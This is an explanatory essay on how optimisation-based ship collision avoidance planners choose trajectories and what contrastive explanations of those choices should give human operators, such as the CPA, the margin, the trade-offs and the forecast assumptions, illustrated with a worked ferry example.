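# Explaining optimisation-based collision avoidance planners to human operators: what an explanation of a trajectory choice must contain

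## How the planner chooses a trajectory and what the operator has to decide

A collision avoidance planner is software that keeps a ship, car or robot clear of other traffic. It compares possible trajectories, which are predicted paths with their timing, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a number calculated by a formula, the cost function, which engineers write so that dangerous, unlawful or wasteful trajectories get higher costs. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) expect such planners at sea to rely on human supervision for the foreseeable future. The supervisor, or operator, watches what the planner proposes and steps in when a proposal looks wrong.

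For example, a ferry is heading north on its usual route when another vessel approaches from the right, on a course that will cross the ferry's bow. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will pass about 200 metres apart in six minutes. The planner proposes a turn of 30 degrees to starboard (to the right), which would take the ferry behind the other vessel. Jose and colleagues let the operator either approve the trajectory or take over control of the ship.

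Taking over is the harder of these. An operator who rejects the turn needs another manoeuvre, and the other vessel has come closer while they were deciding. They may also be out of practice. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next), describes an "automation conundrum": the more a system automates, and the more reliably it does so, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information in mind and be able to take control when they must. Her evidence comes largely from aviation, cars and industrial plants, but nothing about a ship's bridge suggests that the problem would not occur there.

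### Distances and duties at sea

Navigators first judge an encounter by its closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance there will be between two vessels if they follow their predicted paths. For the ferry, the CPA is 200 metres and is six minutes away. Both figures are forecasts that hold only as long as both vessels move as predicted. The simplest prediction is that the other vessel keeps its present course and speed.

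The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, then determine what each vessel must do. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) summarises the rules that matter most to a planner. When two vessels meet head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both must turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. When two vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. The give-way vessel must act early and substantially, preferably by turning to starboard and passing behind the other. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. If the give-way vessel fails to act, the stand-on vessel must manoeuvre, and should avoid turning to port if it can. Any manoeuvre should be large enough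 for the other ship to notice. In the example, the ferry is the give-way vessel, and the planner has proposed the standard response.

The rules contain few numbers, as Eriksen and colleagues point out, so engineers have to choose the ones a planner needs. Many systems treat an encounter as head-on when the two courses are within 6 degrees of opposite, whereas the planner described below uses 22.5 degrees, provided that the other vessel also lies roughly ahead. If a ship approaches from slightly to port on a course 15 degrees from opposite, the wider margin makes the encounter head-on and the planner's vessel must turn to starboard, while the narrower one makes it a crossing and the vessel must stand on. An operator can therefore expect a different manoeuvre from the one the planner chooses, even when both have the same information about the ships' positions.

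### Fifty-two candidates and one formula

*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) presented a planner that later maritime work has widely adopted. It is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which optimises a plan over a predicted stretch of future, carries out only the first part, then plans again. This planner does unusually little optimising. It simulates each manoeuvre in a short fixed list, calculates its cost and picks the one with the lowest cost.

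The list combines thirteen course offsets, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four propulsion commands: nominal speed, slow forward, stop and full reverse. This gives 13 × 4 = 52 candidates. One of them, zero offset at nominal speed, is the nominal trajectory, the path the ship would follow if it made no avoidance manoeuvre. The other 51 are evasive. Johansen and colleagues regard these 52 candidates as the minimum for a typical installation. Allowing one planned change of manoeuvre would raise the number of combinations to 52² = 2704.

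For each candidate, the software simulates the ship much faster than real time, including the effects of the autopilot, rudder, wind and current, and predicts that other vessels will move in straight lines. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the simulation runs. It must be well beyond the time the ship needs to change course or speed substantially, or the planner would detect a collision risk too late to act as early as the rules demand.

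The cost of candidate $k$, which the paper calls its hazard, is

$$H^k(t_0) = \max_i \max_{t \in D(t_0)} \left( C_i^k(t)\,R_i^k(t) + \kappa_i\,\mu_i^k(t) \right) + f(P^k, \chi_{ca}^k) + g(P^k, \chi_{ca}^k)$$

where $t_0$ is the present, $i$ runs over the other vessels, $D(t_0)$ is the set of sampled moments up to the horizon, $P^k$ is the propulsion command and $\chi_{ca}^k$ the course offset.

The central term is the collision risk factor $R$:

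$$R_i^k(t) = \frac{1}{|t-t_0|^p}\left(\frac{d_i^{\text{safe}}}{d_{0,i}^k(t)}\right)^q \quad \text{if } d_{0,i}^k(t) \le d_i^{\text{safe}}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $d_{0,i}^k(t)$ is the predicted distance to vessel $i$ and $d_i^{\text{safe}}$ is a safety distance that engineers set. With typical exponents of $q = 4$ and $p = 1$, halving the distance multiplies the risk factor by sixteen, and doubling the time until the encounter halves it. Johansen and colleagues discount later events because short-term predictions are usually more accurate and leave less time to act. Outside the safety distance the factor is zero, so this term does not favour passing at three times that distance over passing just beyond it.

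$C$ stands for how bad a collision would be. It equals a weight $K_i^{\text{coll}}$ times the square of the relative speed of the two vessels, and so scales with the kinetic energy of an impact. The indicator $\mu$ is 1 when the candidate would break the head-on or the crossing rule with that vessel and 0 when it would not, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. The function $g$ penalises grounding, using the electronic chart. The remaining function covers departures from the plan:

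$$f = k_P(1-P) + k_\chi \chi_{ca}^2 + \Delta_P(P - P_{\text{last}}) + \Delta_\chi(\chi_{ca} - \chi_{ca,\text{last}})$$

Its first two terms penalise slowing down and turning away from the route. Its last two penalise any change from the previous command, so that the ship does not keep changing course or speed.

Holding course adds nothing to $f$, but the 200-metre pass makes $R$ large. A 15-degree turn to starboard adds little to $f$ but, we assume, still leaves the other vessel inside the safety distance. At 30 degrees the ferry passes outside that distance and the collision term drops to zero. The collision term is also zero at 45 degrees, but the offset penalty, which grows with the square of the angle, is 2.25 times as high as at 30 degrees, so the planner chooses the 30-degree turn. A port turn would leave the other vessel close by on the ferry's starboard side and add the rule penalty.

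Several features of the formula limit what anyone can truthfully say about a choice. The double maximum means that a single vessel at a single moment sets the whole collision part of the cost. A candidate that passes three ships too closely therefore has no higher collision cost than one that passes only the worst of them. The vessel that sets the cost is not always the one with the smallest CPA. With a safety distance of 1000 metres and equal relative speeds, a ship passing at 500 metres in five minutes has a risk factor of $2^4/300$, about 0.053, while a ship passing at 450 metres in ten minutes has a risk factor of about 0.041. In this case, a display that gave the closest approach as the reason for the turn would identify the wrong ship.

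The COLREGs also affect several parts of the formula. The indicator $\mu$ is the most obvious, but the weight $K_i^{\text{coll}}$ may depend on whether the ship has the right to stand on, the safety distance should be larger around fishing vessels and vessels with restricted ability to manoeuvre, and the offset penalty is generally heavier to port than to starboard. The planner can therefore choose starboard because of the COLREGs even if $\mu$ never becomes 1.

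Most planners in this family also use constraints, which are limits that a trajectory must respect even when breaking them would lower its total cost. Johansen and colleagues deliberately turned their constraints into penalties, so that the planner can still pick the best available manoeuvre when a collision with at least one vessel looks unavoidable.

The planner repeats the whole procedure with new sensor data at regular intervals, for instance every five seconds, so the proposal can change while the operator is still reading it. Each of the 52 candidates holds one offset over the entire horizon, and the ship returns to its route only because a later round of planning sets the offset back to zero. A plain drawing of the chosen candidate can therefore mislead the operator, because it shows what the planner compared at that instant, which may differ a good deal from the track the ship will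 sail.

### Planners that list and planners that solve

Other planners treat the steering and speed inputs along the horizon as free variables instead of choosing from a list. A numerical optimiser adjusts these inputs step by step, following the gradient (the direction in which the cost changes fastest), until no small adjustment lowers the cost. According to Eriksen and colleagues, gradient-based search can explore every possible control input, so it may find a smoother or lower-cost manoeuvre than any on a list, but in a complicated encounter it is hard to guarantee that it will find a feasible solution in time. It can also settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, although a quite different one may have a lower cost. A planner that uses a list finishes after a known number of simulations and is certain to find the lowest-cost entry.

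Planners for ships now commonly list candidate manoeuvres, partly for these reasons. *COLREG-RRT*, which presents a different kind of planner, describes state-of-the-art MPC for surface vessels as simulating each of a set of course deviations and choosing the one with the lowest cost. Eriksen and colleagues extend the idea by listing sequences of manoeuvres instead of single ones.

The listing planner's choices are much easier to explain because it has already evaluated the alternatives. When it proposes 30 degrees to starboard, it has also simulated and costed 30 degrees to port, slow forward on the present course, and 49 other manoeuvres, so the software can simply look up the lowest-cost port turn. Jose and colleagues chose this planner for their method of generating explanations on ships for this reason. A solving planner returns only one trajectory and its cost. To find out what a port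 turn would have cost, the software must impose a port turn and solve again, with the same risk of running out of time or ending in a local minimum.

This advantage depends on the software storing the separate parts of each cost, because totals of 4.1 and 6.3 don't show why one option scored better than the other. It is also limited to the options engineers put on the list. An officer who would have turned 20 degrees, or turned and then slowed down, will find neither manoeuvre among the 52. The planner's choice has the lowest cost only among the listed options, and Johansen and colleagues are clear that the list must be crafted with care.

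### What people ask when they ask why

Research on explanation suggests that operators usually want something narrower than a general account of how the planner works. Tim Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that most authors regard why-questions as contrastive, meaning that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" Here P is what happened (the fact) and Q is the alternative the questioner has in mind (the foil).

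People often leave the foil unstated, and an answer that assumes the wrong one can be useless. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but his questioner presumably wondered why he robbed anything at all. "Why are we turning to starboard?" is ambiguous in the same way. The operator may mean "rather than to port", "rather than slowing down" or "rather than carrying on", and the answer to each involves a different part of the cost formula.

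According to Miller's survey, some philosophers disagree, holding that a plain question about a fact has no implied foil and should be answered with an unbroken chain of causes. But they also think that people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. On either view, an operator puzzled by a manoeuvre is asking a contrastive question.

Krarup and colleagues showed machine-made plans from three domains to 15 participants and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". The researchers classed 89.9% of the questions as contrastive and about a specific decision. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan contained an action rather than leaving it out, and another 35 asked why it used one action rather than another. For the ferry, the equivalent questions are "why turn at all?" and "why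 this turn and not that one?". The researchers sorted the questions themselves, and a bare "why is it doing that?" counts as contrastive only if the reader supplies the "rather than not". The plans were also sequences of discrete actions, quite different from an encounter with a vessel closing on the starboard bow, so the study is only suggestive evidence about navigators.

Some manoeuvres in the 2016 paper's simulations would prompt such questions. In one head-on encounter the ship turned to port, contrary to what deck officers learn. The other vessel was far enough away that the planner did not apply the COLREGs, and port was closer to the route and clear of shallow water. In a crossing with six vessels coming from starboard, the ship again went to port and passed ahead of five of them. Johansen and colleagues remark that with a lower penalty on reducing speed, it might have slowed or stopped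 to let them all pass. A complete answer to "why not slow down?" would therefore have included a tuning parameter chosen by an engineer.

Replanning raises a different sort of question. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q really happened on another occasion. An operator who saw a 15-degree turn on the screen ten seconds ago and now sees 30 degrees is asking the second question. To answer it, the software has to show what changed between the two rounds of planning, perhaps a new speed estimate for the other ship, rather than compare the chosen trajectory with the other 50 candidates. It can do this only if it has kept a record of the earlier round.

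Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) recounts the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 argument that one need only understand the difference between two cases, and can explain it completely without knowing every cause of either. This applies almost directly to a cost formula, because terms that are equal for both trajectories drop out of the comparison. In open water, for example, the grounding penalty is zero for both the starboard turn and the port turn.

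Comparing two candidate trajectories can also hide errors that affect both. If the radar places the other vessel 300 metres from its true position, the planner evaluates every candidate against that false position, and the comparison can still look sensible. The operator will catch the mistake only by checking the traffic data the planner is using.

### Showing and explaining

That check belongs to what human-factors researchers call transparency. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the logic or reasons behind an action, generally in retrospect. Endsley makes the same distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), where transparency covers the present and near future, while explanation is mainly retrospective and builds the user's lasting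 mental model of how the system behaves. On the ferry, transparency means showing the other vessel's tracked position and predicted path, the CPA, and the proposed course and speed, while an explanation gives the reason for going to starboard rather than port.

The distinction between transparency and explanation is not entirely sharp. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* says a transparent system should show its goals as well as its perceptions and projected actions, and a goal partly explains an action. The distinction still matters when operators have little time. Endsley argues that people making real-time decisions often cannot work through complex explanations, and that a transparent interface is more likely to help them. The National Academies committee took a similar view of dynamic, time-constrained work. In its opinion, explanations mostly improve the operator's mental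 model for future decisions, while the current decision depends on the display.

This applies only partly to accepting or rejecting a ship's manoeuvre. The same committee accepts that an explanation can support a recommended course of action before anyone has decided on it, provided there is time to take it in, and a manoeuvre awaiting approval is such a recommendation. Ships are slow, and six minutes is enough time for a sentence or two, though hardly for a long explanation. How much the explanation adds will depend on the encounter. One of the four experienced mariners who tried the explanations of Jose and colleagues paid them little attention in the first scenario because the trajectory on the screen was enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times in complex situations with several ships, where the drawn trajectory shows the operator which route the planner has chosen but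 not why it rejected the alternatives.

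## What the explanation must contain

The operator can approve the proposed trajectory or take over, so the explanation should include only information that could change that decision. "This trajectory has the lowest cost" does not qualify, because it is true of every trajectory the planner proposes. A printout of all 52 candidates with their cost components probably contains the number that matters, but an operator with six minutes is unlikely to find it.

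A sign that the planner has made a mistake could change the operator's decision, as could a sign that it hasn't when a manoeuvre looks odd. So it makes sense to begin with where a planner can go wrong.

### Four places for a mistake

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a four-stage model of information processing that helps designers decide which parts of a task to automate. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) adapts the model to sort the information that a maritime collision avoidance system should disclose to its supervisor. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, a 2023 talk by van de Merwe, names the adapted stages condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control.

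The information came from a task analysis. According to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the analysis combined onboard observation, interviews and the COLREGs, and 11 navigators took part. Van de Merwe also lists procedures, case studies and expert workshops among the sources. The analysis covered navigators' goals, the decisions and tasks that serve those goals, and the information they need, both for ordinary navigation and for supervision. This is a good way to learn what navigators look at, but it is less useful for learning about planners, because nothing in a navigator's work corresponds exactly to a penalty on changing the previous command. Requirements found this way may well omit that penalty, even when it determines the manoeuvre.

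Condition detection covers what the sensors have found. The planner may have missed a kayak, or classed a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel and given it too small a safety distance. The operator can notice such errors only by comparing the planner's objects with another source, such as a camera, the radar or the view from the window. They need to see every tracked object, its position and type, and whether the sensors are working. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents concept screens for a supervisor's radar display, the fullest of which includes all of this.

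Condition analysis assesses the risk from the objects by working out which vessels matter, what type of encounter each one presents and how close it will come. Here the planner may treat an encounter as head-on when the operator would call it a crossing, or predict a straight path for a ship that is about to follow a bend in the channel. On the concept screens, the ship on a collision course is red, and another ship that matters during the manoeuvre is orange. Labels give the type of encounter, and an indicator around the operator's own ship shows where it could manoeuvre in the next six minutes.

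At the action planning stage, the planner can make a poor choice even when its picture of the situation is correct. An engineer may have set the penalty on slowing down too high, or the best manoeuvre may be missing from the list. For this stage, the screens show the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, the speed, a coming turn of 12 degrees to starboard and the letters GW, for "give way". An operator can see from this what the ship is about to do, but not why the planner chose to turn rather than slow down. Jose and colleagues use the same four stages and place their contrastive explanations at this one.

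Action control is the execution of the plan, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that it involves no further information processing. Problems at this stage are mostly physical, such as a strong crosswind, a slow rudder or an autopilot in the wrong mode. The operator needs to see the planned and actual courses together, and a reason for the manoeuvre would add nothing.

Of the four stages, detection and control mainly require status information, planning requires reasons, and analysis requires some of both. The stages are a good guide to what a system should disclose, but robotics research is more useful for explaining the reasons.

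### Six answers to "why A rather than B?"

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) sorts the possible answers to this question into six kinds. The paper's robot reaches for door handles and water taps, but most of the definitions apply to any planner that minimises a cost subject to constraints, including one for ships.

A cost-based answer is that trajectory A has a lower cost than trajectory B. For example, a 45-degree turn would also keep the ferry clear of the crossing vessel, but would take it further from its route. Brandão and colleagues add that a cost-based answer makes sense only if both trajectories satisfy every constraint, and that to be useful it may have to include what contributed to the difference in cost.

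A constraint-based answer identifies the limits that rule B out: the ferry cannot turn 60 degrees because that track crosses a shoal. Formally, the answer is a set of constraints that would give the expected result if they were removed or relaxed. Finding it means searching through combinations of constraints, and in principle the planner has to solve a new problem for each. Three constraints have 2³ = 8 subsets, and ten have 1024. The planner of Johansen and colleagues treats grounding as a penalty, so "cannot" would be slightly false, because the planner would accept the shoal if every other candidate had a higher cost.

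Sometimes B was better, but the planner did not find it because of how engineers had set up the search. Brandão and colleagues call this an algorithm-parameter-based answer. For instance, a solving planner might start its search from a track that passes ahead of the other vessel, settle into a local minimum there and never reach the better track behind it. The same could happen if it ran out of computing time. With this answer, unlike the others, the operator learns that they were right about B and so has a good reason to take over.

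Design-based answers explain a choice by how the machine is built. For example, a loaded tanker turns instead of slowing down because it cannot lose enough speed in the distance available. If the tanker had a more powerful engine, the planner might have chosen to slow down.

Environment-based answers refer to the surroundings, for example that the ferry would have turned less sharply if a barge had not been anchored on that track. Brandão and colleagues admit that these answers overlap with those about costs and constraints, but keep them separate because they point to something one could change, such as by adding a door or moving furniture. A navigator cannot move a shoal but can radio another ship. In one trial by Jose and colleagues, with two vessels approaching head-on, three of the four mariners declined the planner's manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree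 on a different one, even though the manoeuvre they preferred would have broken a rule. It would have helped them to know which ship had to move, and by how much, for the planner to choose differently.

The last kind clarifies the question. People often ask about a trajectory that the vehicle cannot follow, such as a right-angled turn at full speed. The software then finds the nearest feasible trajectory, asks the person to confirm that they meant that one, and explains the planner's choice by comparing the two. With a listing planner, an officer who asks about a 20-degree turn would get an answer about 15 or 30 degrees, and the display should clearly show this substitution.

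Brandão and colleagues had several readers in mind, including developers who debug algorithms and engineers who redesign robots. An officer on watch can use answers about costs and limits, and sometimes about the environment, but has little use for knowing the ideal engine power. Answers about the algorithm belong mostly in the developer's records, but the operator should know at once if the planner stopped before it finished searching.

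### Eight items for the ferry

The four stages cover the information an operator needs to find a mistake, but not the comparison with other manoeuvres. The six answers include that comparison but assume that the traffic picture is correct. Combining the two schemes gives eight items that an explanation must contain.

The ferry example shows what each one contributes. Suppose both vessels are doing 12 knots on courses at right angles, the other vessel would pass 200 metres ahead of the ferry, and the safety distance is 1000 metres. If the ferry turned 30 degrees to starboard at once, simple geometry gives a new CPA of about 1007 metres.

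The explanation must include the situation as the planner perceives it, for the reasons given under condition detection. There is little evidence that operators would catch a perception error this way. Jose and colleagues gave their planner perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were, so their trials contained no such errors. Their mariners were also unsure whether they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. One reason the researchers suggest is that the display lacked things navigators normally have, such as an electronic chart system, a radar plotting aid or a live camera picture.

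The forecast for other vessels is a separate item, because it can be wrong even when every position is right. If the other ship is really making 11 knots, the same 30-degree turn gives a CPA of about 930 metres, which is inside the safety distance. Jose and colleagues draw the predicted positions of other ships as dots on the map. Naming the assumption as well ("keeps present course and speed") would help, because an officer who knows that a local ferry always turns at the next buoy can then reject it. The trials could not show whether this works, because the researchers had programmed the other vessels to hold straight courses, so the forecast was always right.

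Nobody disputes that the operator must see the chosen trajectory. The explanation should also give the course and speed the ship will follow and when the turn begins. The interface of Jose and colleagues marks the track with dots spaced further apart the faster the ship is going, so the operator can also see the timing.

Naming an alternative trajectory makes clear which "why?" question the explanation answers. If the planner has already simulated that alternative, it also gives an operator who rejects the proposal a tested starting point. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies, calls for systems to present their decisions, the reasoning and alternative actions. *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* also recommends that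 alternative decisions be easy to execute, which would take more than drawing a second track.

The explanation should give the deciding cost or limit in units the operator knows. A navigator can check "1007 metres instead of 200" against the radar, but cannot check a bare cost. Jose and colleagues convert each main cost component into such terms, expressing collision risk as the CPA, a breach of the COLREGs as the rule number, and departures from the planned speed and course as offsets. When the ship that led to the manoeuvre is not the one with the smallest CPA, the explanation needs to include the time to the encounter as well as the distance.

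Published methods are weakest on what the choice gives up. Jose and colleagues build an explanation from the set

$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{\, f \in F \mid f(S,\tau^*) < f(S,\tau') \,\}$$

where $F$ contains all the cost components, $S$ is the situation, $\tau^*$ is the chosen trajectory and $\tau'$ the alternative. Only components on which the chosen trajectory does better can enter this set. By construction, the explanation leaves out everything that speaks for the alternative. An operator can still read the course and speed of each trajectory from a table on the display, but has to work out the consequences alone.

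If the ferry holds the 30-degree turn for six minutes and returns to its route at the same angle, it will go about 1100 metres off the route and arrive about a minute and a half late. Most operators would accept that. The same distance might be unacceptable in a narrow strait or when there is a ferry berth to vacate, and the planner may have no data about the berth. The weights in the cost function reflect how an engineer traded delay against distance. The operator may have good reason to trade them differently, but can do so only if the explanation shows both. Brandão and colleagues similarly note in passing that when there are several objectives, it may be important to explain why a trajectory is the best trade-off between them.

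The margin shows the operator how much room there is for error. The ferry's turn clears the safety distance by 7 metres, while a 45-degree turn would clear it by nearly 390. The collision term is zero in both cases, so the planner chooses the smaller turn. The explanation "keeps outside the safety distance" is true of both turns, but an officer who saw the 7-metre margin might well ask for the 45-degree turn. The software cannot recover the margin from the costs, so it has to calculate it separately.

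Time is the other part of the margin. Du and colleagues (2020, *Ocean Engineering*) use the term "available maneuvering margin" for a ship's capability to avoid a collision. A higher margin means more space and time to carry out a manoeuvre. If the ferry's operator took one minute to approve the 30-degree turn, it would give a CPA of only about 870 metres, and the planner would have to go to the next angle on its list, 45 degrees, to stay outside the safety distance. After two minutes, it would need 60 degrees. The display should therefore show how long the operator has to decide before the proposed manoeuvre will no longer work.

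Compressing all this into one confidence score has a drawback, because a score does not show the officer what to check, as distances in metres and times in minutes do. *When Transparency Fails*, a study of nautical decision support, tested something similar in a simple simulated collision avoidance task. Some of the aid's recommendations came with a single confidence measure linked to the difficulty of the trial. The measure did not increase compliance overall or make the manoeuvres safer, though one experiment with a simple task doesn't settle whether such scores help.

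Finally, the operator needs to know how far ahead the explanation holds. Jose and colleagues produce explanations early so that operators have time to read them. The software simulates all the vessels five seconds ahead, reruns the planner, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the normal course or speed. It then explains that future decision. The simulation has a time limit because predictions become less reliable further ahead. Until the turn begins, the explanation describes a situation that has not happened yet, and a small change can make it wrong. In the ferry example, this would happen if the other vessel slowed by one knot. A useful message would include the condition as well as the time, for instance that the explanation holds as long as the other vessel keeps its speed.

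The table separates what published displays already supply from what follows only by inference from the operator's decision and the cost formula.

| Item | In published displays | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Situation as perceived | Targets, ship types and sensor status (van de Merwe and colleagues) | None |
| Forecast for other vessels | Predicted positions (Jose and colleagues) | The assumption behind the forecast |
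| Chosen trajectory | Track, course and speed (both) | None |
| Named alternative | The nominal trajectory and one other (Jose and colleagues) | None |
| Deciding cost or limit | CPA, rule number or offset (Jose and colleagues) | Time to the encounter, where it decided the choice |
| What the choice gives up | Course and speed of each option, without comment (Jose and colleagues) | Detour and delay |
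| Margin | Where the ship could manoeuvre (van de Merwe and colleagues) | Metres beyond the safety distance, and time left to decide |
| How far ahead it holds | Explanation of a future decision (Jose and colleagues) | The conditions that would overturn it |

### Available, or shown at once

Eight items are a lot for an operator to read while a ship is approaching. Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that displaying everything in their task analysis would overload the supervisor, but that a single piece of information would not convey the system's reasoning. An Australian defence review by DST Group found a similar pattern across studies of autonomous systems, where some transparency seemed to help operators but too much could worsen their performance. The mariners who worked with Jose and colleagues disagreed about when explanations should appear, and the researchers suggest giving them on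 request.

The evidence on overload is mixed. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with 34 navigators that found effects of transparency on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload. This does not show that more information is harmless. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the layers of information that helped them foresee what would happen next, but it also reports a tendency towards passive decisions, so people may like a display and still check less.

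The objection loses much of its force once designers separate what must be available from what must be on the screen at once. Every item in the table should be available. Far fewer need to appear unasked. van de Merwe and colleagues propose showing the decision and the planned action first, because a supervisor probably wants to know above all whether the system can avoid the collision. The analysis behind the decision comes next, and the raw sensor data last. They present this order as plausible and do not test it in that paper. For the ferry, the text on the screen could be as short as this:

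> The planner recommends turning 30° to starboard now. This gives a CPA of 1007 m, only 7 m outside the safety distance, compared with 200 m if we hold course. The turn adds about 1.5 minutes. These figures assume the other vessel keeps 12 knots.

The port turn, the remaining cost components and the sensor status can wait until the operator asks for them.

Zhang and colleagues go further and propose that the software estimate the operator's state, then adjust what it explains and when. This might reduce overload, but the software could then explain the same encounter differently on two occasions. An operator might also take the absence of a warning to mean there was no danger, when the software had withheld the warning because it estimated that they were too busy to read it.

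Information on request also has a weakness, because people request it only when they suspect something. An officer who hasn't noticed the kayak will not check whether it is in the list of tracked objects. The chart must therefore always show the objects the planner is tracking, so that the officer has some chance of noticing a missing one. The display should also show a narrow margin, such as seven metres, without a request, because a navigator who sees a clean track passing behind the other ship has no reason to ask how many metres are left over.

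## Choosing or computing the alternative trajectory

An operator who doubts the ferry's 30-degree turn to starboard may be thinking of a turn to port or a lower speed instead. The software has to choose one alternative, and it needs a specific trajectory with an objective-function value before it can make a comparison. A planner that lists candidates can look up this trajectory, but one that solves for a single trajectory has to compute the alternative, which could even turn out better than the proposed one.

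### Picking from the list

Jose and colleagues compare the chosen trajectory with two others from the planner's list. One is the nominal trajectory, which deals with "why turn at all?". For the other, they name a characteristic of the manoeuvre, such as a port turn, discard every candidate that lacks it, and take the lowest-cost candidate that remains:

$$\tau^{\text{alt}} = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}} \phi(S,\tau)$$

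$\mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}$ is the set of trajectories left after filtering, and $\phi(S,\tau)$ is the total cost of trajectory $\tau$ in situation $S$. The characteristics reflect how navigators talk about manoeuvres, and the researchers discussed them repeatedly with a certified marine officer.

There are five types of alternative trajectory, each defined by a condition on course or speed. The table applies them to the ferry, whose planner has 52 candidate trajectories and proposes turning 30 degrees to starboard at normal speed.

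| Characteristic | Condition on the alternative | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Slower than the chosen trajectory | 39 |
| Port turn | Course offset to port | 24 |
| Starboard turn | Course offset to starboard | 24, including the chosen trajectory |
| Closer to the original route | Smaller course offset, on either side | 12, including the nominal trajectory |
| Farther from the original route | Larger course offset, on either side | 32 |

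Taking the lowest-cost candidate is a good rule. If the best port turn on the list costs more than the proposal, so do the other 23, so one comparison covers them all. The rule also gives the officer a port turn worth considering, rather than a 90-degree turn that no navigator would order.

The filters are rather loose. The starboard filter accepts the ferry's own proposal, so the software has to exclude the proposal to prevent it from being chosen as its own alternative. The "closer" filter keeps the nominal trajectory, so both comparisons can be the same.

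A less obvious problem with the port filter is that it restricts the course but not the speed. In the earlier encounter, both vessels travel at 12 knots on courses at right angles, and the safety distance is 1000 metres. If "slow forward" means half speed and the ferry responds at once, a 45-degree port turn at full speed takes the ferry ahead of the other vessel with a CPA of about 1020 metres. A 15-degree port turn at half speed takes it behind, with a CPA of about 1060 metres. Both avoid the collision term, so the weights on speed, course and rule-breaking determine which has the lower cost. An officer who asks "why not go to port?" almost certainly means the first turn. If the second has the lower cost, the software will instead explain why the ferry should not slow down. Requiring the alternative to keep the proposed speed would fix this.

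The selection rule should work for other planners that choose from a list. Eriksen and colleagues' planner also picks the lowest-cost entry, where the cost is a weighted sum of three terms: alignment with the desired trajectory, closeness to obstacles, and changes of course and speed. Its entries are sequences of manoeuvres, so an officer might also want characteristics such as "turn later" or "return to the route sooner", which the five above do not cover.

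### Who names the characteristic

Jose and colleagues picked the characteristics for their trials by hand, choosing for each scenario one that a seafarer would be likely to think of. They did this for simplicity, and note that other researchers often leave the choice to the supervisor. Choosing by hand was sensible for a first trial, but the results are little evidence of how well software would choose, because people who knew the encounters made the choices. Three of the four officers would have preferred to select the alternative themselves.

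Letting the operator choose the alternative removes the need to guess which one they want, and five buttons would be enough for the five characteristics. But choosing takes time and assumes that the operator has an alternative in mind. Krarup and colleagues point out that some users don't, and question a plan only to find out what else was possible.

Software could instead cover every alternative at once. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does something like this for software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. When a question leaves the foil unstated, the method explains the choice against each valid foil and keeps every factor that appears in at least one of those explanations. A foil is valid if the agent could have started on it at the same choice point. This is manageable when there are few foils, as when an agent that wants coffee has to decide whose card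 to fetch. The ferry's planner has 51 valid foils, and the merged explanation would probably include nearly every term in the cost function.

A third possibility is to predict the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares foils that the system predicts, foils that the person enters and random foils. Its hypotheses were that predicted foils would teach people more than random ones and that people would prefer them to entering their own. The study is about learning to make decisions rather than supervising a ship, but the three options are the same.

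At sea, a rough guess at which alternative the officer has in mind may often be enough. The COLREGs prescribe a standard response to most encounters, and when a planner departs from it, for instance by turning to port in a head-on encounter, the officer will almost certainly wonder about the standard response. When the planner follows the rules, as the ferry's does, the officer is more likely to question the speed or the size of the turn. The software could therefore start with a default and let the operator switch to another characteristic, as one of the officers suggested. A planner that lists candidate trajectories already has their costs, so it can prepare all five alternatives before the operator asks.

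### Solving again with a restriction

Without a list, the software has to compute the alternative. Krarup and colleagues turn the user's suggestion into a constraint, add it to the original problem and run the same planner again. The software checks the new plan against the original problem and shows the two plans side by side, with their costs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes contrastive plans as the result of imposing the user's foil on the planner as constraints.

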